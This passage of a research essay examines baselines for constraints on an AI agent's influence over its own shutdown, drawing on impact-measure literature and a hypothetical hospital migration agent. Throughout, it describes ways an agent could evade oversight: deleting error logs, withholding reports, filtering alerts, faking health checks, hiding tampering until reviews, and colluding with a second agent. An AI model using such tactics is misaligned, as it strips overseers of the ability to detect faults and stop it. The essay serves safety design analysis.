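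Finally, nothing in Correction indicates whether the shutdown is an instruction from people or just a hazard, and AUP treats both alike. *Towards a New Impact Measure* points out that its result on accepting shutdown covers anything that might disable the agent, even if nobody designated it as an off-switch. For example, AUP would penalize an agent with a nearly empty battery for plugging itself in.

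A later gridworld, in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), separates the two cases. It has two tiles that shut the agent down, only one of which is the designated shutdown tile, and the agent can disable each by pushing a button. The method tested there rewards the agent for accepting the shutdown signal rather than penalizing departures from a baseline. The reward is an estimate of what the agent would get by rejecting the signal, plus a bonus.

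Later work on AUP focused on side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended it to large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects. Overman and Bayati revived AUP for language-model agents in 2026 and still let the designer choose the baseline action, which might be a minimal code patch, the move with the fewest ethical violations, or staying put.

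## Is doing nothing a neutral baseline?

"Doing nothing" is an ambiguous baseline for a shutdown constraint, although it looks like the natural one because an agent that does nothing can hardly be interfering with anything. It can mean at least three things: the whole world, including the agent, stays frozen as it is now; the agent is idle while the rest of the world carries on; or the agent is silent while its overseers wait to hear from it. Idleness and silence were the same in the Correction gridworld because a timer controlled the shutdown, regardless of whether the agent reported anything. They can differ when the decision is made by a person, who may be expecting a report.

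### The frozen world

A commenter on Krakovna's 2020 post suggested keeping the car from running the red light by comparing both braking and driving on with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Braking then changes less than driving on. Turner replied that he liked this baseline but that it gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The commenter was puzzled, since the agent seemed to have the least impact if it let people switch it off. Turner answered that in the current state the agent is on and can stay on, so accepting shutdown is a large departure from that state.

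With the auxiliary reward from the timer example, the agent would receive a penalty of 250 for accepting shutdown and none for disabling the switch. The closely related starting-state baseline had this effect on Turner's agent in Correction, but not on Krakovna's.

For shutdown influence, the problem arises even without auxiliary rewards. Nobody decides anything in a frozen world, so the baseline chance of shutdown is zero. In the hospital, ordinary work then has an influence of +10 points, the truthful report +80 and deleting the error log +2. A two-sided constraint would permit only actions that make shutdown impossible, so the agent would have to do more to prevent it than delete the log. A one-sided constraint would never forbid anything, because no action can lower the chance of shutdown below zero.

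### Falling asleep at the wheel

While the agent is idle, people can still decide to stop it. Their decision will depend on what the agent was in the middle of doing.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) says the belief that refusing is safe comes from chatbots. A chatbot prevents harm by refusing to write harmful text, because the harm is in the text itself, but an agent that refuses to act can leave its user stranded.

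Krakovna and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, debated a similar driving case while discussing what people mean when they say that someone has had an impact on them. Shah objected that the stepwise inaction baseline compares other drivers with drivers who suddenly fall unconscious. Everyone who keeps driving would then have a huge impact on you, because the alternative is roads full of crashes and traffic jams. Krakovna replied that the comparison could instead be with drivers who never left their garages.

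Shah saw two problems with using the garage as the baseline. A training episode has a definite start, but it is unclear when the comparison should begin for a person. The roads in the baseline would also be permanently empty, so you would always feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph. He preferred to compare a driver's behavior with what other people expected the driver to do. By that measure, normal driving has almost no impact and falling asleep has a large one. Krakovna pointed out that expectations are subjective and hard to elicit, and that a person's expectations may not be consistent. Shah agreed that he had no clear way to turn his version into code. He was not proposing it as a penalty, though he thought the driving case also counted against using the stepwise baseline in a penalty.

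Doing nothing can cause an emergency if the agent is partway through a task. Suppose the hospital agent has switched off the old database and not yet switched on the new one. If it does nothing now, doctors cannot open any records, and the chance that someone stops the agent is, say, 95%. If it finishes the job as usual, the chance is 10%. Finishing therefore has an influence of −85 points, and a one-sided constraint, which forbids lowering the chance of a stop, rules it out. A two-sided constraint, which forbids changing the chance in either direction, also rules it out, but would permit the agent to cause some unrelated trouble that made a stop 95% likely, because that matches the baseline. If the baseline is instead that the agent never began the migration, the old database is still running and there is no emergency.

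Inaction can also make a shutdown less likely. Suppose the agent's job includes forwarding alerts from a monitoring system to the reviewer. If it does nothing, the reviewer sees no alerts and has less reason to step in. But when doing nothing is the baseline, an agent that fails to forward an alert counts as having no influence. Soares and colleagues also want an agent to tend to repair a shutdown button that breaks, a requirement that Thorstad sets aside in his version of the problem. Under the same baseline, leaving the button broken counts as no influence, while repairing it raises the chance of shutdown, so a two-sided constraint forbids the repair.

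### Alarming silence

The hospital's reviewer expects a report every evening. If none arrives, the chance of a stop is 60%.

In the original example the agent had found a serious fault, but the problem with silence arises even without one. Suppose the work is sound and the usual report is accurate. The reviewer reads the same report as before and stops the agent 10% of the time. If no report arrives, the reviewer cannot tell why and stops the agent 60% of the time, also as before. An accurate report of sound work therefore lowers the chance of a stop by 50 points. The formula counts this reduction as influence, even though the reviewer has good reason to be reassured.

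Under a strict two-sided constraint, the agent has to keep the chance that the reviewer stops it at 60%. It can do that by doing nothing all day. If it wants to make progress on the migration, it has to worry the reviewer just enough to keep the chance at that level, for example by attaching an unexplained warning to its report or by writing the report carelessly.

An easier way is to do the work and not file the report. If the reviewer sees only the reports, unreported work looks the same as no work. The chance of a stop is 60% and the influence is zero, so even a one-sided constraint permits it. With silence as the baseline, the agent may work in secret but may not work and report it, which is the opposite of what a designer who wants people to oversee the agent would want.

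The reviewer's reaction to silence can also change. If the comparison restarts each evening, a silent evening has zero influence by definition. But after two weeks of silent evenings, the reviewer may no longer worry about them, and the chance that they shut the agent down after one might fall from 60% to 5%. A one-sided constraint would then permit ordinary work. The agent would have gained that permission by teaching the reviewer to ignore a warning sign, without breaking the rule on any evening.

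The longer the no-op lasts, the more alarming the silence is. If the agent does nothing for one second and then carries on as usual, nobody notices, and the chance of a stop stays near 10%. But a comparison that short can miss an escape from shutdown, which is why Turner and colleagues used longer rollouts. In the hospital, a longer rollout simulates a whole day without work or news, which would alarm people.

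### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer automatically stops or restarts a system that shows no sign of activity for a set time. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes one in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs AI agents for other companies. By default, the service shuts down a session's virtual machine after 15 minutes of inactivity and starts a new one when the next request arrives. An agent working in the background can prevent the shutdown by answering the service's regular checks with the status "HealthyBusy".

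On such a service, a long enough rollout of no-ops almost always ends in a stop, so the baseline chance of a stop is close to 100%. Nearly everything that keeps the agent running, including a truthful "HealthyBusy", then counts as a large reduction in that chance. A false "HealthyBusy" from an agent with no task left has the same effect on the timer, so it counts as the same amount of influence.

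If a designer counted only the stops that a person orders, the constraint would not forbid an agent from faking a health check to avoid being stopped. Leaving out automatic stops would work for a timer that merely clears away unused machines, but the AWS service also stops machines that fail its health checks, and many safety mechanisms are automatic.

### Winding down safely

One reply to the sleeping driver example is that a sensible driver pulls over before stopping. Similarly, the null action could be a safe wind-down instead of a sudden halt.

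Industry has long made this distinction. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), explains that operators cannot simply switch off a chemical plant, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Instead, they shut it down in a set order until it reaches a defined safe state. Machinery standards likewise distinguish cutting the power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop procedure that brings them to a "halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state.

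*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, lists steps that would suit software. After an interruption, the agent should make no further changes, hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, then report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume. The framework uses this list to judge whether agents obey an interruption, but a designer could also use it to define the null action. In the middle of the database switchover, the hospital agent would also need to switch the old database back on. Doctors could then open their records, and the baseline would no longer be a 95% chance of an emergency stop.

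But someone has to write such a procedure for every kind of task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better form of inaction for their car, but concede that such inaction is hard to define without reference to the task. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the agent's surroundings. Perez describes a common arrangement in which a plant moves towards its safe state whenever it loses power or a signal. A hospital could keep the old database running until the agent confirms that the new one works, so that doing nothing would be harmless at every point.

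Designers also need to decide who chooses the wind-down. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* prices the risk of an action by comparing it with a safe default. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is logging the proposed deletion. A contract fixes these defaults in advance so that the agent's operator cannot see the prices and then pick the default that gives the lowest one. A shutdown constraint needs the same protection. Under a one-sided constraint, an agent that could choose its own wind-down would do best to pick one during which overseers would rarely stop it, because a lower baseline chance of being stopped permits more actions.

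Even a well-chosen wind-down may not be a neutral baseline for shutdown. The procedure in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* ends with the agent paused until someone lets it resume. If a pause counts as shutdown, the baseline chance of shutdown is 100%, and the constraint is stricter than it was with silence. If a pause does not count, the chance depends on how the reviewer judges an agent that abandoned the migration for no apparent reason. The reviewer may be as alarmed as they would be by silence, even though the wind-down keeps the patients safe.

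Another possible baseline is an agent that hands every decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that uses this baseline for agents that can hand over any decision. It avoids abandoned tasks as long as a competent person is ready to take over at each step. However, Kosoy's baseline is for measuring how well an agent performs, not its influence on shutdown, and a hospital might well switch off an agent that handed all its work back to the staff.

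### Adding a status report

If silence is the problem, the agent could do nothing and say so. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They let 12 language models quit a task at any time by giving an explanation. In 144 scenarios, the models had simulated tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks, and instructions that left out something important.

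When the prompt only mentioned the option to quit, safety scores rose by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. When it also told the models when they must quit, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under those instructions, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Its helpfulness started at only about 1 out of 3 and hardly changed. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that the models were mostly quitting tasks they would have handled badly.

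An explained no-op is therefore easy to add to an agent, although these models needed firm instructions to use it. The experiment does not show how overseers would react, because another language model scored the results and nobody read the explanations to decide whether the agent should keep running.

Suppose that in the hospital example, we replace silence with a fixed message that the agent did no work today and changed nothing. The reviewer is less alarmed but still wonders why the agent is idle, and the chance of a stop is 30% (another invented figure). Ordinary work now has an influence of −20 points instead of −50. That is an improvement, but a one-sided constraint still forbids the work.

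When the no-op includes a message to overseers, the baseline depends mostly on what the message contains. If the idle agent files the usual report, the chance of shutdown is 10% and ordinary work has zero influence, but the report describes work the agent has not done. If the message includes the fault, the chance may be close to 80%. Similarly, counting a "HealthyBusy" reply to the watchdog as part of the no-op keeps the timer from firing in the baseline, but the reply is false if the agent has nothing to do.

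### Forbidding only reductions

Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown because he does not assume it is undesirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A one-sided constraint also drops this ban. It lets the hospital agent report the fault under every baseline considered so far except a near-certain stop, and lets an agent repair a broken shutdown button.

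It does not solve the problem of alarming silence, because the 50-point change is a reduction. To work, an agent still has to raise the chance of a stop to at least 60% by hiding its reports or worrying the reviewer.

With the hospital figures, a one-sided constraint needs a baseline chance above 2% to forbid deleting the log, but no higher than 10% to permit ordinary work. The table compares this range with the different meanings of doing nothing, and gives influence in percentage points.

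| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Baseline chance of a stop | Influence of ordinary work | Influence of deleting the log | What a one-sided constraint permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world is frozen | 0% | +10 | +2 | Both |
| Idle, with a fixed message | 30% | −20 | −28 | Neither |
| Silent | 60% | −50 | −58 | Neither |
| Idle during the switchover | 95% | −85 | −93 | Neither |
| Idle until a watchdog fires | 100% | −90 | −98 | Neither |

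None of them falls between 2% and 10%. At a different hospital, a reviewer might stop a silent agent 5% of the time, and the constraint would work as intended. But that would be luck, because how people react to silence depends on how much news they expect, not on how much the agent's other conduct misleads them.

Silence would work as a baseline in this example with a tolerance of 50 points, which permits ordinary work at −50 and still forbids the deletion at −58. But to choose that tolerance, the designer has to know that ordinary work leads to a stop 10% of the time. A designer who knows that could instead use ordinary work as the baseline, as a reference policy.

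## Should the baseline be fixed at the start or reset at every step?

Migrating a hospital's records takes days, and the reviewer decides every evening whether to stop the agent. If the baseline is the agent doing nothing, the designer also has to choose when that inaction begins. It begins on the first day under an initial inaction baseline, while under a stepwise inaction baseline the starting point resets each day.

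To separate this choice from the problem of alarming silence, suppose idle days are common at this hospital and the reviewer draws no conclusions from them. The numbers are again invented.

### Giving back earned trust

At first, the reviewer is wary of the new agent and has a 20% chance of stopping it on any evening. The agent works well and reports accurately, so the reviewer gradually relaxes. If the agent is idle for a day, the reviewer's opinion is the same as it was the evening before. Influence is measured in percentage points.

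| Day | Chance of a stop after today's work | If idle since day 1 | If idle today only | Influence, initial inaction | Influence, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 20% | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 15% | 20% | 18% | −5 | −3 |
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 15% | −8 | −3 |
| 4 | 11% | 20% | 12% | −9 | −1 |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 11% | −10 | −1 |

With a tolerance of 3 points, a one-sided constraint permits all five days of work under the stepwise baseline but only the first day under the initial inaction baseline. From day 2, the initial baseline requires the agent to keep the chance of a stop at 17% or more. By day 5, the agent would have to make the reviewer suspicious enough to raise that chance 7 points above what the agent's record warrants. It could do this by writing careless reports or leaving small errors for the reviewer to find. This is offsetting, because the agent would be undoing the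 trust it had earned, just as it would undo its rescue of the vase.

The stepwise baseline still counts earned trust as influence, but only on the day the agent earns it. With no tolerance, the stepwise constraint would forbid even the first day's work.

Trust does not always make a stop less likely. In a 2026 Anthropic study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted more often when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. A good record might therefore raise the chance of a stop when something seems unusual. A two-sided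 constraint with a fixed baseline would then push the agent to make its overseers less alert.

### Tampering that becomes the default

Now suppose that on day 1 the agent installs a filter in the monitoring system, which will hide certain alerts from day 3. A fault in the migration is going to trigger those alerts on day 3. A reviewer who sees them has a 50% chance of stopping the agent, and one who doesn't has a 10% chance. (This example leaves out changes in trust.)

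With a stepwise baseline, the filter's influence depends on the length of the rollout. If the rollout ends on day 1 or day 2, installing the filter has no influence, so a constraint permits it. If the rollout reaches day 3, the influence is −40 points, so a constraint forbids installing the filter and a penalty applies once.

Once the filter is in place, it is part of the stepwise baseline. On day 3 the chance of a stop is 10% whether the agent works or does nothing, so leaving the filter alone has zero influence. Removing it has an influence of +40. A one-sided constraint allows the agent to remove the filter but gives it no reason to, and a two-sided constraint forbids removing it. The agent is in the same position as the car that has already accelerated towards the red light.

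The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to remove the filter. If the agent had been idle since day 1, there would be no filter and the chance of a stop would be 50%. Leaving the filter in place therefore has an influence of −40 on every evening that it hides the alerts.

Longer rollouts help a stepwise baseline only if they are long enough to include the effect. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong points out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that a stepwise penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing. An agent that has built a second agent to act for it can therefore do nothing and incur no further penalty, whatever the second agent does. The filter is a very simple second agent. Its effects can be counted only when the agent installs it, so with seven-day rollouts, a filter that starts working on day 9 would escape the constraint.

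### Many small shifts

A tolerance for each step lets small reductions add up. Suppose the agent mutes one source of alerts a day, and each lowers the chance of a stop by 3 points. Every change passes the stepwise test, but after 15 days the chance has fallen from 50% to 5%. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent would fail on day 2, when the total drop reaches 6 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem that a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each choice seems well suited to their concerns.

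One remedy is to add up the stepwise entries. In the trust table, the five stepwise entries sum to −10, which is also the initial inaction entry for day 5. The two must match because an idle day doesn't change the chance. Each stepwise entry is therefore the change since the previous evening, and when the entries are added, the values in between cancel.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses the same cancellation to set a charge for risky actions. The charge for an action is the increase it causes in a running measure of total risk, so splitting a large action into many small ones doesn't reduce the total charge. The agent starts with a fixed budget and may act only if a cautious estimate of the charge fits within what is left.

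A shutdown constraint could likewise give the agent a budget of 10 points for the whole migration. The agent could then mute three sources of alerts but not a fourth. However, five days of good work would also use up the 10 points, and from day 6 the agent could not earn any more trust. A limit on the total behaves much like a fixed baseline with a tolerance of 10 points, because the total is the same however the agent made a stop less likely.

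The designer also has to decide whether undoing a change should reduce the agent's penalty. *Foundations* gives no credit for actions that reduce risk, so under its rules removing the filter would not lower the penalty. Naiff and Goel describe a measure that does give credit, because at each step it adds the change in the agent's distance from the baseline, which can be negative, and the total depends only on the final distance. This gives the agent a reason to remove the filter, but also a reason to give up the reviewer's trust.

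Nayebi deals with gradual loss of oversight by adding a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1. Each action raises the meter by a risk the designer has assigned to it, plus random noise. An action is permissible only if its expected effect on the meter is no worse than that of a no-op in the same round. This rule leaves no margin for the agent to exploit repeatedly. But the assigned risks are never negative, so no action is expected to lower the meter, and the agent has no reason to restore oversight that people have already lost.

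Noise can still change the meter's reading. Nayebi proves that if the agent commits no other safety violation, the probability that the meter exceeds a level λ within *T* rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2*T*)). For a level of 0.9, this bound is 96% over ten rounds and 99.6% over a hundred. The true probability may be much lower, but the proof guarantees little for a long task.

### What the agent does next

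A rollout needs a policy for the steps after the current one, and the choice of policy can reverse the verdict. For example, one agent mutes the alerts on day 1 to avoid false alarms during the database switchover, and plans to unmute them on day 2. Another agent permanently installs the filter on day 1, but would install it on day 2 if it did nothing on day 1.

The table shows the influence of each agent's action today on the chance of a stop on day 3. It again leaves out trust.

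| Assumed after today's action | Assumed after today's no-op | Mute today, unmute tomorrow | Install the filter today, or else tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops | No-ops | −40 | −40 |
| The agent's own plan | The agent's own plan | 0 | 0 |
| The agent's own plan | No-ops | 0 | −40 |

With no-ops on both sides, the rollout leaves the alerts muted forever, so the first agent appears to be tampering. Lindner and colleagues suggested simulating the agent's own policy in cases like this.

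Using the agent's own plan on both sides of the comparison clears the first agent, but it also clears the second. If the second agent does nothing today, it installs the filter tomorrow, so installing it today appears to make no difference. An agent determined enough to tamper would therefore never be measured as having any influence. The same flaw produced the comparison of 250 with 249 in the AUP timer example.

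The mixed comparison in the last row gives the right answer for both agents on day 1, but it depends on the first agent keeping to its plan. On day 2 the muted alerts are the default, so the constraint gives the agent no reason to unmute them.

The mixed comparison also brings back the problem of earned trust. Armstrong notes that rolling out the agent's actual policy effectively turns the stepwise baseline into an initial inaction baseline starting when the rollout begins. So on day 1, a plan for five days of good work would already count as −10 points on the fifth evening.

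Krakovna's 2020 post suggests setting a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of no-ops. In a reply to a reader, Krakovna adds that this requires a complete model of the environment, whereas no-op rollouts require only a prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing. The designer would also have to hold the agent to the plan that the penalty was based on.

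No-op rollouts are less unfair to the first agent than they seem, because it can change how it mutes the alerts. If it sets the mute to expire on day 2, the alerts come back even if the agent never acts again, and its influence on day 3 is zero. A strict constraint with no-op rollouts therefore favours actions that are safe to abandon halfway, which is useful in an agent that people may switch off at any time.

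### Armstrong's time-inconsistency argument

An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong (2020) argues that impact penalties make agents time-inconsistent. He considers this a defect because others can take reward from such an agent and give nothing in return.

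In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button eight steps along a corridor. Its AUP penalty uses one auxiliary reward, for standing on a red button south of the corridor. The robot's main reward doesn't depend on the red button, but as it walks to the blue one, its distance from the red button falls from seven steps to three and then rises back to seven. Each step changes how much the red button would be worth to an agent that headed straight for it, and AUP penalizes the robot for each change.

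Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, the red button is worth 1 and the blue button 5. The robot's discounted reward for walking to the blue button is 5 × 0.8⁸ = 0.84. On the way, the value of the red button rises from 0.8⁷ = 0.21 to 0.8³ = 0.51 and falls back again. The penalties add up to 0.60, which leaves 0.23. (Armstrong also includes a 46-step detour that stays further from the red button, but with these values its reward is close to zero.)

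Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 12 turns without using up a turn. It can no longer reach the red button before turn 15, so the button's value falls to 0.8¹⁵ = 0.035 and the robot incurs a single penalty of 0.17. After that, the time at which it could reach the button depends only on when the block ends, so walking along the corridor brings no further penalties. The robot ends up with 0.66 instead of 0.23, so it would give up as much as 0.43 to block itself, even though it was never going to go south.

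Armstrong's argument applies to the stepwise, starting-state and initial inaction baselines, so it gives no reason to prefer a fixed one. His original title named only the stepwise baseline, and his introduction still describes the argument that way. His example also uses that baseline, comparing each move with standing still. He then extends the argument to the other two, which both compare the robot with one that stays seven steps from the red button. The real robot is penalized for getting closer, so it gains by making sure it cannot reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

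In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong traces the problem to the penalty's dependence on what the agent could do in future, which lets the agent lower the penalty by restricting its own options. Shutdown influence with no-op rollouts does not have this weakness, because the chance of a stop if the agent does nothing more doesn't depend on what else it could have done. The weakness would return if a designer measured how far the agent *could* lower the chance of a stop. The agent might then offset the penalty for other actions by giving up a week's access to the monitoring system, which it never meant to use.

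The agent that mutes alerts during the switchover has a different disagreement with its later self. If the constraint judges the agent by its own plan, it needs its later self to unmute the alerts, but its later self has no reason to. The agent therefore has reason to set an automatic expiry, which is time-inconsistent by Armstrong's definition but is also what the hospital wants. Turner similarly commented on Armstrong's post that an agent's willingness to restrict its later capabilities is sometimes good.

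### Resetting at authorised reviews

A designer could keep the baseline fixed between reviews and reset it at each one. Suppose that on the evening of day 5, hospital staff examine the migrated records, the agent's access and the monitoring settings, and approve another week of work. The baseline chance of a stop is now 10% instead of 20%, so the agent has no reason to undo the trust it has earned. It would still need a tolerance of 10 points to complete the first week.

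This resembles Krakovna's hybrid baseline, except that a decision by people, rather than a task reward, restarts the comparison. The agent must not be able to trigger the restart. *Foundations* warns that its protection against splitting fails if someone can reset the count by opening a new session, relabelling an action or routing it through another agent.

The main weakness is that the baseline set at a review includes anything the staff overlooked. If they miss the filter on day 5, leaving it in place counts as zero influence from then on. An agent that has installed a filter would therefore benefit from keeping it hidden until the review is over.

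Repeated approvals can also let quality drift. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a regulator that approves a series of updates to medical AI software. Under policies with no guaranteed limit on errors, quality regularly declined gradually from one approved version to the next, an effect called "bio-creep". Two policies that did limit the error rate controlled this decline without blocking many useful updates.

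One safeguard for a shutdown constraint would be to reset the baseline only for changes the staff have seen and approved. The trust the agent earned through five days of checked work would become part of the new baseline, but the agent's influence through the hidden filter would still be measured against the baseline from day 1. The constraint would then need separate baselines for different changes, and someone would have to keep a record of what each review covered.

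### A duty to undo known tampering

Another design keeps the one-sided stepwise test and adds a rule that the agent must undo any tampering it knows about. This gives the right result in both hospital cases. The agent keeps the reviewer's trust, because earning it was not tampering, and removes the filter as soon as it recognises what the filter does. This duty has to rank above the task, or the agent could delay removing the filter until it had finished the migration. A two-sided constraint would also need an exception, since removing the filter raises the chance of a stop by 40 points.

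The designer now needs a definition of tampering that does not come from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues suggest a possible starting point in their work on side effects. Given a causal graph of the environment, the agent would leave alone the effects of reaching its goal and could undo its other effects. For example, trust that comes from a correctly migrated database is an effect of reaching the goal, but the filter is not. However, they have no such rule for tasks without a distinct goal state, such as a migration that earns reward for each batch of records.

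Limiting the duty to known tampering also gives the agent a reason not to check whether its changes affected the monitoring system, so the designer would need to require those checks. The duty would also miss a series of reductions that are each too small to count as tampering, so the designer would still need to keep a running total between reviews. If the agent removes the filter on day 5 without telling anyone, the reviewer will see new alerts but still won't know about the ones from days 3 and 4.

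## Can the baseline be a world without the agent?

With an agent-absent baseline, we compare the agent's conduct with a world in which nobody ever switched it on. Nobody in that world expects a report from the agent, so the lack of one doesn't alarm a reviewer as a running agent's silence would. The hospital still uses its old database, and its staff copy records across by hand or not at all.

The comparison works for vases, which are whole or broken whether or not an agent is present. It doesn't work directly for shutdown, because people cannot shut down an agent that isn't there. If an absent agent counts as shut down, the baseline chance of shutdown is 100%, and a one-sided constraint forbids anything that keeps the agent running. If it counts as not shut down, the chance is 0% and the constraint forbids nothing. The hospital also might not have a reviewer in that world, since it may have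 hired one only to watch the agent.

A designer who wants this baseline therefore has to compare something other than the chance of shutdown, such as how ready people would be to stop a system like this one, or how much they could still achieve.

### Readiness to stop a system like it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three data checks fail in one evening. If the hospital had never switched this agent on, its reviewer would stop any agent with that record 50% of the time. The real reviewer has spent months reading the agent's reassuring explanations of failed checks and would stop it only 20% of the time. Because the explanations made the reviewer 30 percentage points less likely to stop the agent, a one-sided constraint forbids them, even if they were accurate and the reviewer had good reason to relax, which is the problem of earned trust again.

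This comparison misses the deletion of the error log. Without the log, neither the real reviewer nor one who had never dealt with the agent would see any sign of the fault. Comparing readiness detects changes to the overseers but not to the evidence they receive. To catch the deletion, a designer would have to ask what overseers would decide if they had the missing log, which is a different baseline.

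### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare whole worlds instead. They want a powerful AI that makes a few more paperclips or filters a few more emails and otherwise leaves things much as they would have been without it. Its goal is to maximise

*U = u − μR*

where *u* is success at the task, *R* is a penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's weight. The task term has an upper limit and the penalty does not, so the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by doing its task extremely well.

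To define *R*, they need the probability of each possible outcome if the AI had never turned on, so there must be some chance that it stays off. They imagine sending the start signal down a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal arrives and ¬*X* the event that the gas blocks it. The chance of ¬*X* can be very small, because the probability of an outcome *given* ¬*X* doesn't depend on how likely ¬*X* is. The gas also helps isolate the AI's effect. If the AI stayed off because its designers had lost confidence in it, the two worlds would differ for that reason too.

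The positions of individual particles will differ between the worlds whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* stands for one combination of values, one version of the penalty is the largest gap in probability for any combination:

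*R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|*

The variables in this penalty must not be too directly connected with whether the AI is on. They therefore cannot include whether the AI has shut down or how much electricity it uses, though they could include the whole county's electricity use. A designer could also include indirect signs of oversight, such as how many alerts reach the staff and who has the password for stopping agents.

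Switching an AI on can also have large effects by chance. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to count this as high impact, because any number of small events could have decided such an election. Their penalty therefore compares what someone could predict about the two worlds in advance, rather than how they happen to turn out.

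A harder problem is that people whose AI fails to start will probably try again. If the gas blocked the hospital agent's signal on Monday, an engineer would restart it on Tuesday, and the world "without" the agent would contain the same agent one day late. Suppose the agent installs its alert filter on its first day in either world. By Friday both worlds have the filter, so installing it appears to make no difference. AUP's one-step comparison had the same flaw. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to methods for making the AI disregard later attempts to start it, but omit the details from the paper.

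Low impact can also conflict with oversight. Another of their measures is how much evidence a later observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever been on. They compare a low-impact AI to an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no record. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see that it is active, which removes the effects of its mere existence but also prevents a reviewer from supervising it.

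The penalty can also fail if people learn that the AI has done anything. That news might influence economic policy and later AI development, and then no value of μ would work, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact. One possible fix is to exempt the AI's output message, so that the penalty compares worlds in which the same message went out, with a backup system sending random messages when the AI is off. But a hospital agent influences its reviewer mainly through its nightly report, so exempting the report would leave most of its influence on its own shutdown unmeasured.

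Several low-impact AIs could still have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each one indifferent to the others' existence, which they call a patch. They also show how people could use this indifference deliberately. In their example, two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off and the laser misses anyway, so each counts its own output as harmless, but the laser hits when both are on.

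The same arrangement could defeat a shutdown constraint. Suppose alerts reach the hospital's reviewer by email and by phone, and either is enough. One agent mutes the emails and another mutes the phone. If each agent assumes the other is off, it concludes that the reviewer will still get the alert. Both agents then pass the constraint, even though no alert reaches the reviewer.

### Non-obstruction

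Turner proposed a comparison in 2020 that concerns what people can achieve, not how the world looks. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves people no less able to achieve any of them than leaving it off. Let *S* be the set of goals and pol(*P*) the plan a person would follow if their goal were *P*. Then for every *P* in *S*:

*V(P, pol(P), on) ≥ V(P, pol(P), off)*

Here *V* is how well the person can expect to do by the standard of *P*, given how the AI behaves.

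Turner illustrates this with a small game. A person first decides whether to switch an AI on. If they leave it off, they can choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. The table adds invented payoffs of 2 for a person's favorite option, 1 for their second favorite and 0 for their least favorite, and a final column in which the AI lets the person choose.

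| The person's order of preference | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI lets the person pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes, donuts, dogs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Donuts, pancakes, dogs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dogs, donuts, pancakes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs the second and third people, and one that always picks donuts obstructs the third. Only the AI that leaves the choice to the person obstructs nobody. Turner argues that this is the real benefit of an AI that people can correct. People don't know exactly what they want or whether they have specified it properly, and a correctable AI leaves them able to achieve many different goals.

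However, non-obstruction does not require the AI to accept shutdown. Turner describes an AI that greatly increases what people can do and then lets them determine their own future. Such an AI passes the test even if nobody can correct it. In the hospital, deleting the error log passes if the hidden fault turns out to be harmless, but fails if the fault corrupts prescriptions, because staff who want accurate records would have done better with the old database.

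The designer also has to choose *S*. Turner leaves out goals such as "nobody ever activates an AI", which any AI would obstruct. He offers non-obstruction as a way of understanding why people want correctable AI, not as a rule for selecting an agent's policy, since working out what people could achieve for every goal would be extremely hard.

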